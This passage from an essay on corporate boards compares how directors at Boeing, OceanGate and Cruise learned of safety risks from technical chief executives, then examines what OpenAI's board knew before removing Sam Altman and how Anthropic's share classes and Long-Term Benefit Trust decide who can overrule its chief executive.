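At that stage, Zurn had to take the shareholders' allegations as true, though many of them drew on internal Boeing documents. On that basis, she allowed a claim that the directors had breached the Caremark duty by having no reporting system for safety and by ignoring the warning from the first crash. The claims against the directors survived but those against the officers did not, according to *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. The directors objected in the *Director Defendants’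 Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the judge had seen only a partial record. They settled two months after the ruling, so neither account was tested at trial.

The directors needed no knowledge of flight software to ask useful questions, such as what the aircraft would do if the sensor failed again and how likely another crash was before the new software was ready. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addressed the second question within about five weeks of the Lion Air crash, estimating that without a fix the MAX might crash about 15 more times over the life of the fleet. A director who heard that number would have found it hard to wait for the regulators to finish. It is much less certain that a director would have known to ask about MCAS before the first crash, when few people outside Boeing had heard of it.

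The board replaced Muilenburg in December 2019. Under the settlement, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to change how its board worked. Zurn's later opinion in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) lists the main changes. Boeing set up an independent board committee on aerospace safety and a safety organisation that reports to both that committee and the chief engineer. It promised to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and it separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. Separately, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation to resolve a charge about the FAA's evaluation of the MAX.

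### OceanGate and the Titan

Rush also had a degree in aerospace engineering, had worked as a flight test engineer and had built his own aeroplane. Michigan Public (2025) describes him as the man who designed and piloted the Titan, the submersible that imploded on June 18, 2023, killing him and four other people. But his training was in aircraft, and the Titan's most important part was a carbon-fibre hull that had to withstand deep-sea pressure repeatedly. Rush was therefore working outside his field, where Islam and Zein's findings suggest that expertise helps less.

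OceanGate had plenty of evidence that the Titan was dangerous. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) records that the first Titan hull was damaged and went out of service in 2019. OceanGate never had anyone work out how many dives the second hull could survive. It relied on a monitoring system to warn of trouble but did not analyse the data properly. People heard a loud bang as the Titan surfaced from a dive in July 2022, and the hull's strain gauges gave different readings on later dives. The company carried on without properly inspecting the hull, and stored it outdoors through the Canadian winter before the final expedition.

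Rush therefore had the data but may not have understood them. Some of his employees had told him plainly that the vessel was unsafe. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, wrote a report criticising the first hull and the lack of testing. OceanGate fired him, and he filed a whistleblower complaint with the government's workplace safety agency, which did not investigate it in time. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate also fired other senior staff and used the threat of dismissal to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. According to the radio station WCMY, Rush also threatened outsiders who warned him, many of them with lawsuits.

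The Titan never had an independent review, which The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* calls standard practice for such vessels. No government had registered the Titan, and no government or recognised inspection body had certified it. By 2023 OceanGate also had few experienced employees left. The Coast Guard concluded that the lack of independent review and experienced staff allowed Rush to ignore inspections, data analysis and maintenance completely.

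OceanGate's board had six members at the time of the accident and met regularly. Rush was mainly responsible for controlling what information reached it. One director, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, told investigators that Rush did not seek much input from the board. At meetings, Rush explained what the company was going to do, the directors asked some general questions, and the board decided by consensus. The admiral could not recall any director disagreeing or raising a concern about whether the Titan complied with regulations.

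When OceanGate announced the admiral's appointment in 2013, he said he hoped to bring "operational and regulatory expertise" to the industry. The admiral later told investigators he had repeatedly warned Rush that he himself had no background in regulation and was not a naval architect or engineer. He also said Rush "was and always will remain to me a hero". His account is unusually direct evidence of the deference that Hamdani and Kastiel describe, but it is one director's recollection after the accident, and the Coast Guard did not reconstruct what the board heard at each meeting.

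Some of the other directors also had relevant expertise. One was an electrical engineer with a master's degree in physics, and a former director of engineering told the Coast Guard that this man was responsible for the hardware of the hull's monitoring system. He was probably the director best able to judge whether the system was reliable, but he would have been judging his own work. A former astronaut who had piloted submersibles joined the board in May 2022, 13 months before the accident.

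The directors could have learned a good deal from the company's paperwork. Customers had to sign a waiver that mentioned death nine times and stated that no regulatory body had certified the vessel. A director who read it might have asked why not. The crew's checklist had 105 items for before a dive and 29 for afterwards, but none covered the hull or its monitoring system. A director could have noticed that without any engineering knowledge. The directors could also have asked to speak to Lochridge and to see the strain readings from before and after the bang.

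The waiver also made the Titan sound more thoroughly tested than it was. It put the vessel's record at fewer than 90 dives, 13 of them to the depth of the Titanic. This was literally true, but the figure included dives made with a hull that OceanGate had scrapped, and the hull that customers were about to board had made only 35.

The Coast Guard called the accident preventable and found that Rush's negligence had contributed to the other four deaths. It would have referred the case to the Department of Justice if he had lived. The investigators said OceanGate had also needed proper corporate governance, but their main finding was about its engineering, testing and maintenance.

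### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Vogt's engineering work makes him technically expert, although he left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology without a degree. He was a programmer who had built robots since his teens, and he co-founded the video company Twitch before starting Cruise in 2013. He became Cruise's chief executive some time after GM bought the company in 2016.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

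Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators or assess whether the cars were safe. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) notes that Cruise paid for the work.

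At first Cruise's leaders did not know about the dragging. They had a 14-second video that ended too early to show it, and they were angry that news reports blamed their car for the whole accident. Vogt joined the discussion by midnight. People at a 12:15 a.m. meeting recalled that he wanted to show the media only the four seconds in which the Nissan hit the woman, to avoid showing her injuries. One recalled him saying that nothing would go to the media without his approval. Cruise's 12:53 a.m. press statement left out the dragging because the people who wrote it had not heard about it.

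At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted a message saying that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. At 6:28 a.m. employees received a 45-second video of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leadership and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging and had discussed it by that morning.

During the day, Cruise staff briefed several regulators and city officials. They planned to let the full video "speak for itself" and did not bring up the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented the officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise kept giving journalists an incomplete account even after it had the full video.

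Some of the evidence counts against a deliberate cover-up. Cruise sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within hours of their meeting, and employees said they had openly discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude, among other things. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report had left out the dragging. This admission deserves more weight than the earlier finding by Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise was paying, but it does not establish what Vogt personally intended.

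There is much less evidence about the board. Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response* reports that GM owned about 79% of Cruise's parent company and that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, led Cruise's board. Quinn Emanuel observed that Cruise still ran largely independently of GM. The firm's assignment covered Cruise's dealings with regulators, officials and the media, and its principal findings do not establish when the directors or GM learned of the dragging. They knew by the time the firm was briefing both boards on its investigation, which began on October 25. We cannot tell whether, in the three weeks before the investigation began, Cruise's managers kept the dragging from the directors or the directors knew and left it to management.

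Cruise's board had the easiest question to ask of the three. Any director could have asked to see the whole video and understood it. Directors could also have asked whether anyone had told the regulators in words about the dragging, which would have exposed the weakness of relying on the video to inform them. Neither question required Barra's training as an electrical engineer.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on October 24, saying that Cruise had not told the department about the dragging and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped driverless rides everywhere, and Vogt and other senior executives resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). The trade publication CBT News reports that nine leaders left in addition to the co-founders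 and that Cruise laid off 24% of its workforce. GM blamed poor leadership and hoped that admitting this would help get its cars back on the road, Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reported in January. By the end of 2024, GM had stopped funding the taxis.

### Concealment, confidence or a missing system?

Boeing is the clearest case of a missing reporting system. Before the first crash, nobody had asked managers to report regularly to the directors on safety, so managers had no need to hide anything. The directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, allegedly lacked regular safety reports too, which suggests that Muilenburg's engineering background had little to do with the gap at Boeing. His knowledge mattered more after the crash. If he assured the directors that the MAX was safe and left out the internal review that called its software a safety issue, that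 was at least filtering, and it was concealment if he did it knowingly. The case ended before a court could rule on this.

Rush seems to have been sincerely overconfident, and the best evidence is that he kept diving in the Titan himself. Even so, the Coast Guard found that he made sustained efforts to present the Titan as indestructible, based on safety margins that nobody had confirmed. He probably believed the vessel was safe and regarded people who disagreed as obstacles, so he saw no need to give his board their side. OceanGate's board met regularly, so it had a reporting system of a kind, but its information came through Rush.

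At Cruise, an engineer worked out within about six hours that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and told everyone in the emergency discussion. The company's leaders failed afterwards, when they decided what to tell outsiders. Cruise concealed the dragging from the government by filing a false report, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether anyone concealed it from the board.

The chief executive's technical expertise probably did the most harm at OceanGate. The admiral deferred to Rush as a pioneer, and might have pressed a chief executive from finance harder about who had checked the hull. At Cruise, the crucial fact was visible on a video, so Vogt's technical knowledge gave him little advantage over the directors, though it did not help them much either. All three chief executives could have used their expertise to explain a danger to the board early, but there is no sign in these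 investigations that any of them did.

### Why three failures cannot give a failure rate

We chose these cases because something went badly wrong under an engineer, so they cannot show how often expert chief executives fail. Suppose that 100 makers of dangerous products have expert chief executives and 100 do not, and that three companies in the first group and six in the second have a serious accident. Someone who studied only the three accidents under experts might conclude that experts are dangerous, although their companies had half as many accidents as the others. To compare the two groups, we would also need to know about the accidents under other chief executives and about the companies that had no accidents.

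Aircraft makers and robotics companies often choose engineers to lead them, so engineers will be in charge during many of these companies' failures, whether or not engineers are better at preventing failures. A serious accident prompts investigators to collect emails and question directors. If a chief executive had instead warned the board in time that a hull was unsafe, and the company had quietly scrapped it, there would have been no inquiry and probably no public record.

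That makes it hard to find the opposite case, in which a technically expert chief executive brings the board bad news and the board acts on it. The closest, though partial, example here is Boeing after the settlement. David Calhoun, chief executive for most of that period, had studied accounting, and most of the bad news came in routine reports from management.

According to Zurn's 2026 opinion, the new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. Managers told the directors about defective parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft and an inexperienced workforce. In December 2022 they rated staffing, quality, the supply chain and the state of the factories as yellow or red risks to the MAX production plan, and said they had delayed its target dates by months. This was unwelcome news because the company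 needed to deliver more aircraft, but managers gave it to the board without an accident forcing them to.

Better reporting did not prevent the next accident. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back. Zurn dismissed the shareholders' suit over this accident because the reports showed an attentive board and contained no warning clear enough to make the board's inaction look like bad faith.

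Managers told the directors in 2023 that efforts to stop employees from wrongly certifying work as complete had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But nobody could have told them about these particular bolts, because the workers had not recorded removing them.

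## What was OpenAI's board told before it removed Sam Altman?

OpenAI's directors heard bad news from the chief executive's colleagues, not from him, and it did not take an accident for the news to reach them. The board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with it, but gave the public no examples. In 2026 several of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and their testimony covers much of what the directors had heard before the dismissal and who had told them.

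OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a commercial company, and the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive. The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were the AI policy specialist Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo. Fama and Jensen had expected boards to include insiders who could contradict one another, and Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, was able to do that.

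### ChatGPT and the uninformed board

Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board with its oversight.

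Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that the release happened "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She therefore had a reason to help his case, but her account matches Toner's.

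Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and they almost certainly knew that ChatGPT was coming. But none of the insiders on the board seems to have thought to tell the outside directors, so having insiders on the board did not help on this occasion.

Altman may have thought ChatGPT was too minor a release to mention. If so, he was filtering what the board heard, which would be concealment only if he knew the directors would want to hear about it. Either way, the directors lost the chance to ask before the release what the company had done to test the product.

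### The deployment safety board

OpenAI also had a deployment safety board, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department.

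McCauley told the court about the same claim and connected it with GPT-4 Turbo's launch in India. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* instead lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to Altman's removal. These may be separate episodes, because GPT-4 came out about eight months before GPT-4 Turbo. The worry in each case was that a model could reach users before the panel had reviewed it.

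It is not clear that this put anyone in more danger. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a weak source, reports that Murati made sure the panel reviewed the model anyway, but another account suggests that the panel did not review it. Sutskever, who passed the accusation to the directors, later testified that he did not know whether the review took place.

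Murati's testimony is also about what Altman told her, and he may never have said the same thing to the directors. It still mattered to them, because a chief executive who would mislead his own chief technology officer about a safety check might also mislead the board. A skipped review also produces no findings, so the directors could read every safety report they received without learning that one was missing.

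Toner doubted that the reviews were very reliable. She told the court that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. So even an honest account of a review would have left the directors relying on the staff's judgment. But the directors could have checked whether a review had happened without understanding the models or the tests. They could have asked the panel for a list of the models it had reviewed and compared it with a list of the models OpenAI had released.

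### The 52-page memo

Sutskever gave his account in a deposition on October 1, 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed possible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession for various reasons. According to Toner, the process that led to the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her and confided his concerns.

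In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive shares more information with a friendly board. The model doesn't cover how that friendliness affects what subordinates tell the board. At OpenAI, a subordinate told the board more after it had become less friendly to the chief executive. A board that is close to the chief executive may therefore hear more from him but less from the people under him.

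After some discussions, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence. He thought it was probably D'Angelo who asked whether he had screenshots. He then wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

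Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He believed the directors should dismiss Altman.

According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Murati and Sutskever had an advantage over the directors because they worked with Altman every day and could compare what he told different people. They also understood the technology well enough not to need him to explain it.

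But Sutskever had checked very little of what he passed on. His memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Nor did he speak to Kwon about the memo's section on the deployment safety board. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not talked to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

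The memo suggested several people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever did not know whether they had done so and did not remember discussing it with them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters, and now saw second-hand information as a reason to investigate further.

The memo may still be right. Murati has since testified to the claim about the legal department herself, so that accusation has better support now than when the directors relied on it. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he put at about $7 billion during the trial, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. These interests gave him good reasons to protect OpenAI, which makes his repeated statement under oath that he had thought Altman a liar somewhat more credible. They may also have made it easier for him to admit that his research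 for the memo was poor.

Secrecy probably explains some of the lack of checking. Every extra person the directors questioned might have warned Altman, and Sutskever was convinced that Altman would then stop the discussions. The directors kept the group small and were able to finish their discussions, but they had mostly one person's screenshots and few people who could vouch for them afterwards.

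The directors could check one accusation for themselves. McCauley said Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had recently published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. The other director could check Altman's claim by asking McCauley. The accusation had nothing to do with technology, but unlike Murati's story, it concerned a false statement made directly to a board member.

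### Did Altman deceive the directors?

*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings". KTVU quotes him as accepting that there had been "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion. If he is telling the truth about his intentions, he did not deliberately conceal information from the board, though he may still have filtered what it received. Altman had more to lose than any other witness, because Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job, but his accusers were not neutral either. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss him and lost their seats when he returned, and Murati now has her own AI start-up.

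Toner said no single action led to the decision. She described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Looking for a pattern is a reasonable way to judge whether someone is trustworthy, since any one omission may be an accident. But outsiders will find the pattern hard to assess, because each example looks small on its own and the argument depends on how many there were.

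Murati, who supplied most of the evidence, called her concerns "completely management related" and did not see them mainly as a matter of safety. She said she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She was worried that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another. In a September 2022 document, she had already complained about "constant panic" and changing priorities.

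This kind of disorder can still weaken oversight of technology risk. Suppose Altman had told Murati that a model did not need a safety review but told the panel that the review was going ahead. Murati and the panel could then have given the directors honest but contradictory reports. A board can't oversee a safety process if the people running it disagree about what the chief executive has decided.

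After Altman's return, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the review found a breakdown in trust had prompted the removal, not concerns about AI safety. OpenAI's defenders can fairly cite this finding against the theory that the directors had discovered a frightening new model. It also fits Toner's own explanation of why the directors acted, but it does not establish whether they were right to distrust Altman.

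Concerns about trust and safety also overlap. Directors who rely on the chief executive to tell them which models have passed a safety review cannot oversee safety if they don't believe him, even if they have no complaint about any particular model.

Outsiders can't judge how well the reviewers tested the accusations, because OpenAI released only a summary of their findings, in March 2024. Zilis testified that her biggest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but was by then too far removed from the investigation to assess it.

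The trial did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors in 2023. That question was not one of Musk's claims, and it came up because his lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had filed his suit too late, so it never had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The judge adopted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal.

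### Why the removal lasted only days

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. On November 16 four of them, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, signed a document that ended his employment and made Murati interim chief executive, but he was back in charge within five days.

More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them all to work under Altman. Many also had money at stake. After the dismissal, an investment firm paused a nearly complete deal that would let employees sell some of their shares, and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had not demanded Altman's return and had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. The job offer made such a demand unnecessary, because it let employees carry out their threat without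 much risk.

Murati was the first to sign the letter. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, which exasperated Toner because Murati's own information was a large part of it. Toner said that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team this, and was waiting to see how events would turn out without realizing that she was the one determining them.

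Murati could have reassured the staff by saying what she had told the board. But giving the board evidence about Altman did not mean she had agreed to replace him, and the directors seem to have relied on her support without confirming it. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. The board soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider, which employees also complained about in their letter.

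Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. On the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, the board discussed merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed the idea, which soon failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The discussion supports his criticism, because the board would not have needed it if it had settled who would run the company before dismissing Altman.

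*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, says the board failed because the directors, who had come to distrust Altman, could not convince the company's executives and employees that he should go. The directors kept their evidence secret both while they gathered it and afterwards, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that would not explain itself.

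Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The argument was logically sound for a non-profit that exists to make AI safe, but it was a terrible one to put to people whose jobs and savings were at stake. It was also doubtful in practice, because the staff would have gone on building the same technology at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no authority.

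Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter, and later said he had wanted to save the company. Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had removed him, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and D'Angelo stayed. Murati testified that the problems with Altman continued after his return. People with similar complaints had by then seen most of his critics on the board lose their seats.

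In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board with formal authority loses real authority because management knows more. OpenAI's directors had learned a good deal by November 2023 but still lost because employees and investors could leave. Better information might still have helped if the directors had checked the main accusations with Kwon and others, and then given staff two or three examples that those people would confirm. Preparing a successor who had agreed to take the job would have helped too. OpenAI's safety committee has since gained explicit power to halt a release, which is a narrower step than dismissing the chief executive and may be easier to defend.

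### Altman was not the expert

Altman has never worked as an AI researcher, and he seems to have depended on his subordinates for technical questions. In her 2022 document, Murati complained that he would tell her a team was failing while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She urged him to come to her for information and to set up in-depth reviews until he understood the situation. If she described him fairly, Altman had some of the same trouble following the company's work as his directors did.

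This did not prevent the alleged concealment. The directors say they did not hear in advance about a product launch. Altman allegedly misreported a lawyer's opinion and a fellow director's wishes, and Field notes that he was also accused of misleading people about his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. Hiding any of these things would not require technical expertise. Altman knew about them, or could speak about them with authority, because he was the chief executive.

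The case therefore counts against the view that a board worried about being misled is safer with a non-technical chief executive. But it is weak evidence about whether a technical one would have been more candid. An expert might have seen that ChatGPT would matter and told the directors about it, or might have misled them about something harder to check than a legal opinion, such as the results of the panel's tests.

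The OpenAI case gives some support to the idea that experts elsewhere in a company can be a board's best source of information. Like Sutskever, David Lochridge at OceanGate had relevant expertise and put his warnings in writing, but Stockton Rush could fire him. Altman could not remove Sutskever so easily, because Sutskever had a seat on the board and could talk to the other directors without asking permission. Even so, Sutskever was frightened enough to use disappearing emails.

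A source like Sutskever might be less useful to a board whose chief executive was the company's leading scientist. Directors who heard Sutskever contradict Altman about AI had good reason to believe Sutskever. If he had contradicted someone with an equally distinguished research record, they might not have known whom to believe. They would also have found a disagreement about test results harder to investigate than Altman's alleged statement about the legal department.

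Insiders also have personal motives. Murati felt that Altman had undermined her. One of the lies Sutskever alleged involved his own position, since he said Altman had told him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. These grievances do not make the two unreliable, and without them the board probably would not have received 52 pages of evidence against Altman. But a board that depends on such people will hear about a risk only when one of them is unhappy enough to speak. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before he thought the directors would listen.

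## Who can overrule the chief executive at AI developers now?

In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive but could not prevent his return. AI developers have since written more detailed rules about who may overrule whom. Anthropic's rules are the most useful for judging how a board can check a technical expert, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an AI researcher.

Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, 2026, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release; that power depends on who elects the directors.

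### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic describes five classes of stock in its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
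| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its one Class T share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders fill the other three seats through their one Class F share. Two of those seats belong to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Anthropic had not named the third director when Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) described the plan in September.

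Amodei cannot decide alone how to vote the Class F share, because at least four of the seven founders must agree. If they cannot agree, its votes divide in the same way as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders of Anthropic hold a much larger share of the votes than of the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about 10% of the company, and would own about 2% after giving away the 80% of their holdings they have pledged to charity. They would still have 50.1% of the general votes. This gap between votes and ownership weakens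 the safeguard that Fama and Jensen saw in large ownership, though 2% of such a valuable company is still a great deal of money.

### What it would take to dismiss Amodei

Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive, so the four directors elected by the trust could remove Amodei even if the other three objected. If those four refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would. The founders' 50.1% would not prevent this because it does not apply to the trust's seats. By contrast, a chief executive who holds most of the votes for the whole board, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can replace directors who oppose him.

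The trust has a majority on the board only when it fills all four of its seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, it had filled only three by October 7. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left six board members, half of them elected by the trust, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

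If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a new model that summer and the other three had not, Amodei would have had the deciding vote on his own company's release. He could not have used it where he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably include a vote on his own dismissal. The trustees could have ended this arrangement at any time by appointing a fourth director, so it is better evidence that the trust was slow to act than that it lacked power.

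Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. Boeing agreed to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair after the 737 MAX crashes. Anthropic has separated them too, but a brother and sister who both manage the company hold them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that she also sits on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this work, but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, which has allowed it to have a less independent committee. Reed Hastings of Netflix is the lead independent director.

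Some of the people best able to contradict Amodei on a technical question are his fellow founders. Besides the two Amodeis, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Several of them are leading AI researchers. Fama and Jensen wanted knowledgeable colleagues like these on the board, but at Anthropic their formal power is in shareholder votes, which are too rare to settle whether a model is safe. A founder who quits can also lose his place in the group that controls the Class F share, so one who resigned over safety might lose his vote.

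### Can the founders take power away from the trust?

A sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust with Anthropic call this a "failsafe" that protects shareholders against the trustees, and they designed the required majority to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees and shareholders can also agree to amend the arrangement, as could the trustees and directors before the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.

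How well the trust is protected depends on the size of that majority and who can assemble it. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic would not publish the trust agreement or even the percentages. It inferred that the terms were probably embarrassing, since the company could have published good ones with little downside. Buyers in Grossman's model reason the same way about a seller who doesn't disclose a product's quality. The inference is weaker here because companies often keep agreements private on their lawyers' advice, but Anthropic was asking the public to trust this one.

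Secrecy remained a complaint as Anthropic prepared to go public. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German translation of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Loops had found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trustees, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

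The prospectus came out four days after the Bilanz report. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the check on Amodei lasts only as long as enough of his colleagues want it to.

This check may still be worth something, because Amodei would have to persuade most of his co-founders and a large part of his staff, which would be difficult to do quietly. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its stated purpose might refuse. But they own shares in the company, and OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees have a formal part in the decision, so they would not need to threaten to resign.

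The trust will gain power if the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to take over quickly. Even if the trust's special share passed to someone else, the directors would have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose.

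### What do the trustees and directors know about AI?

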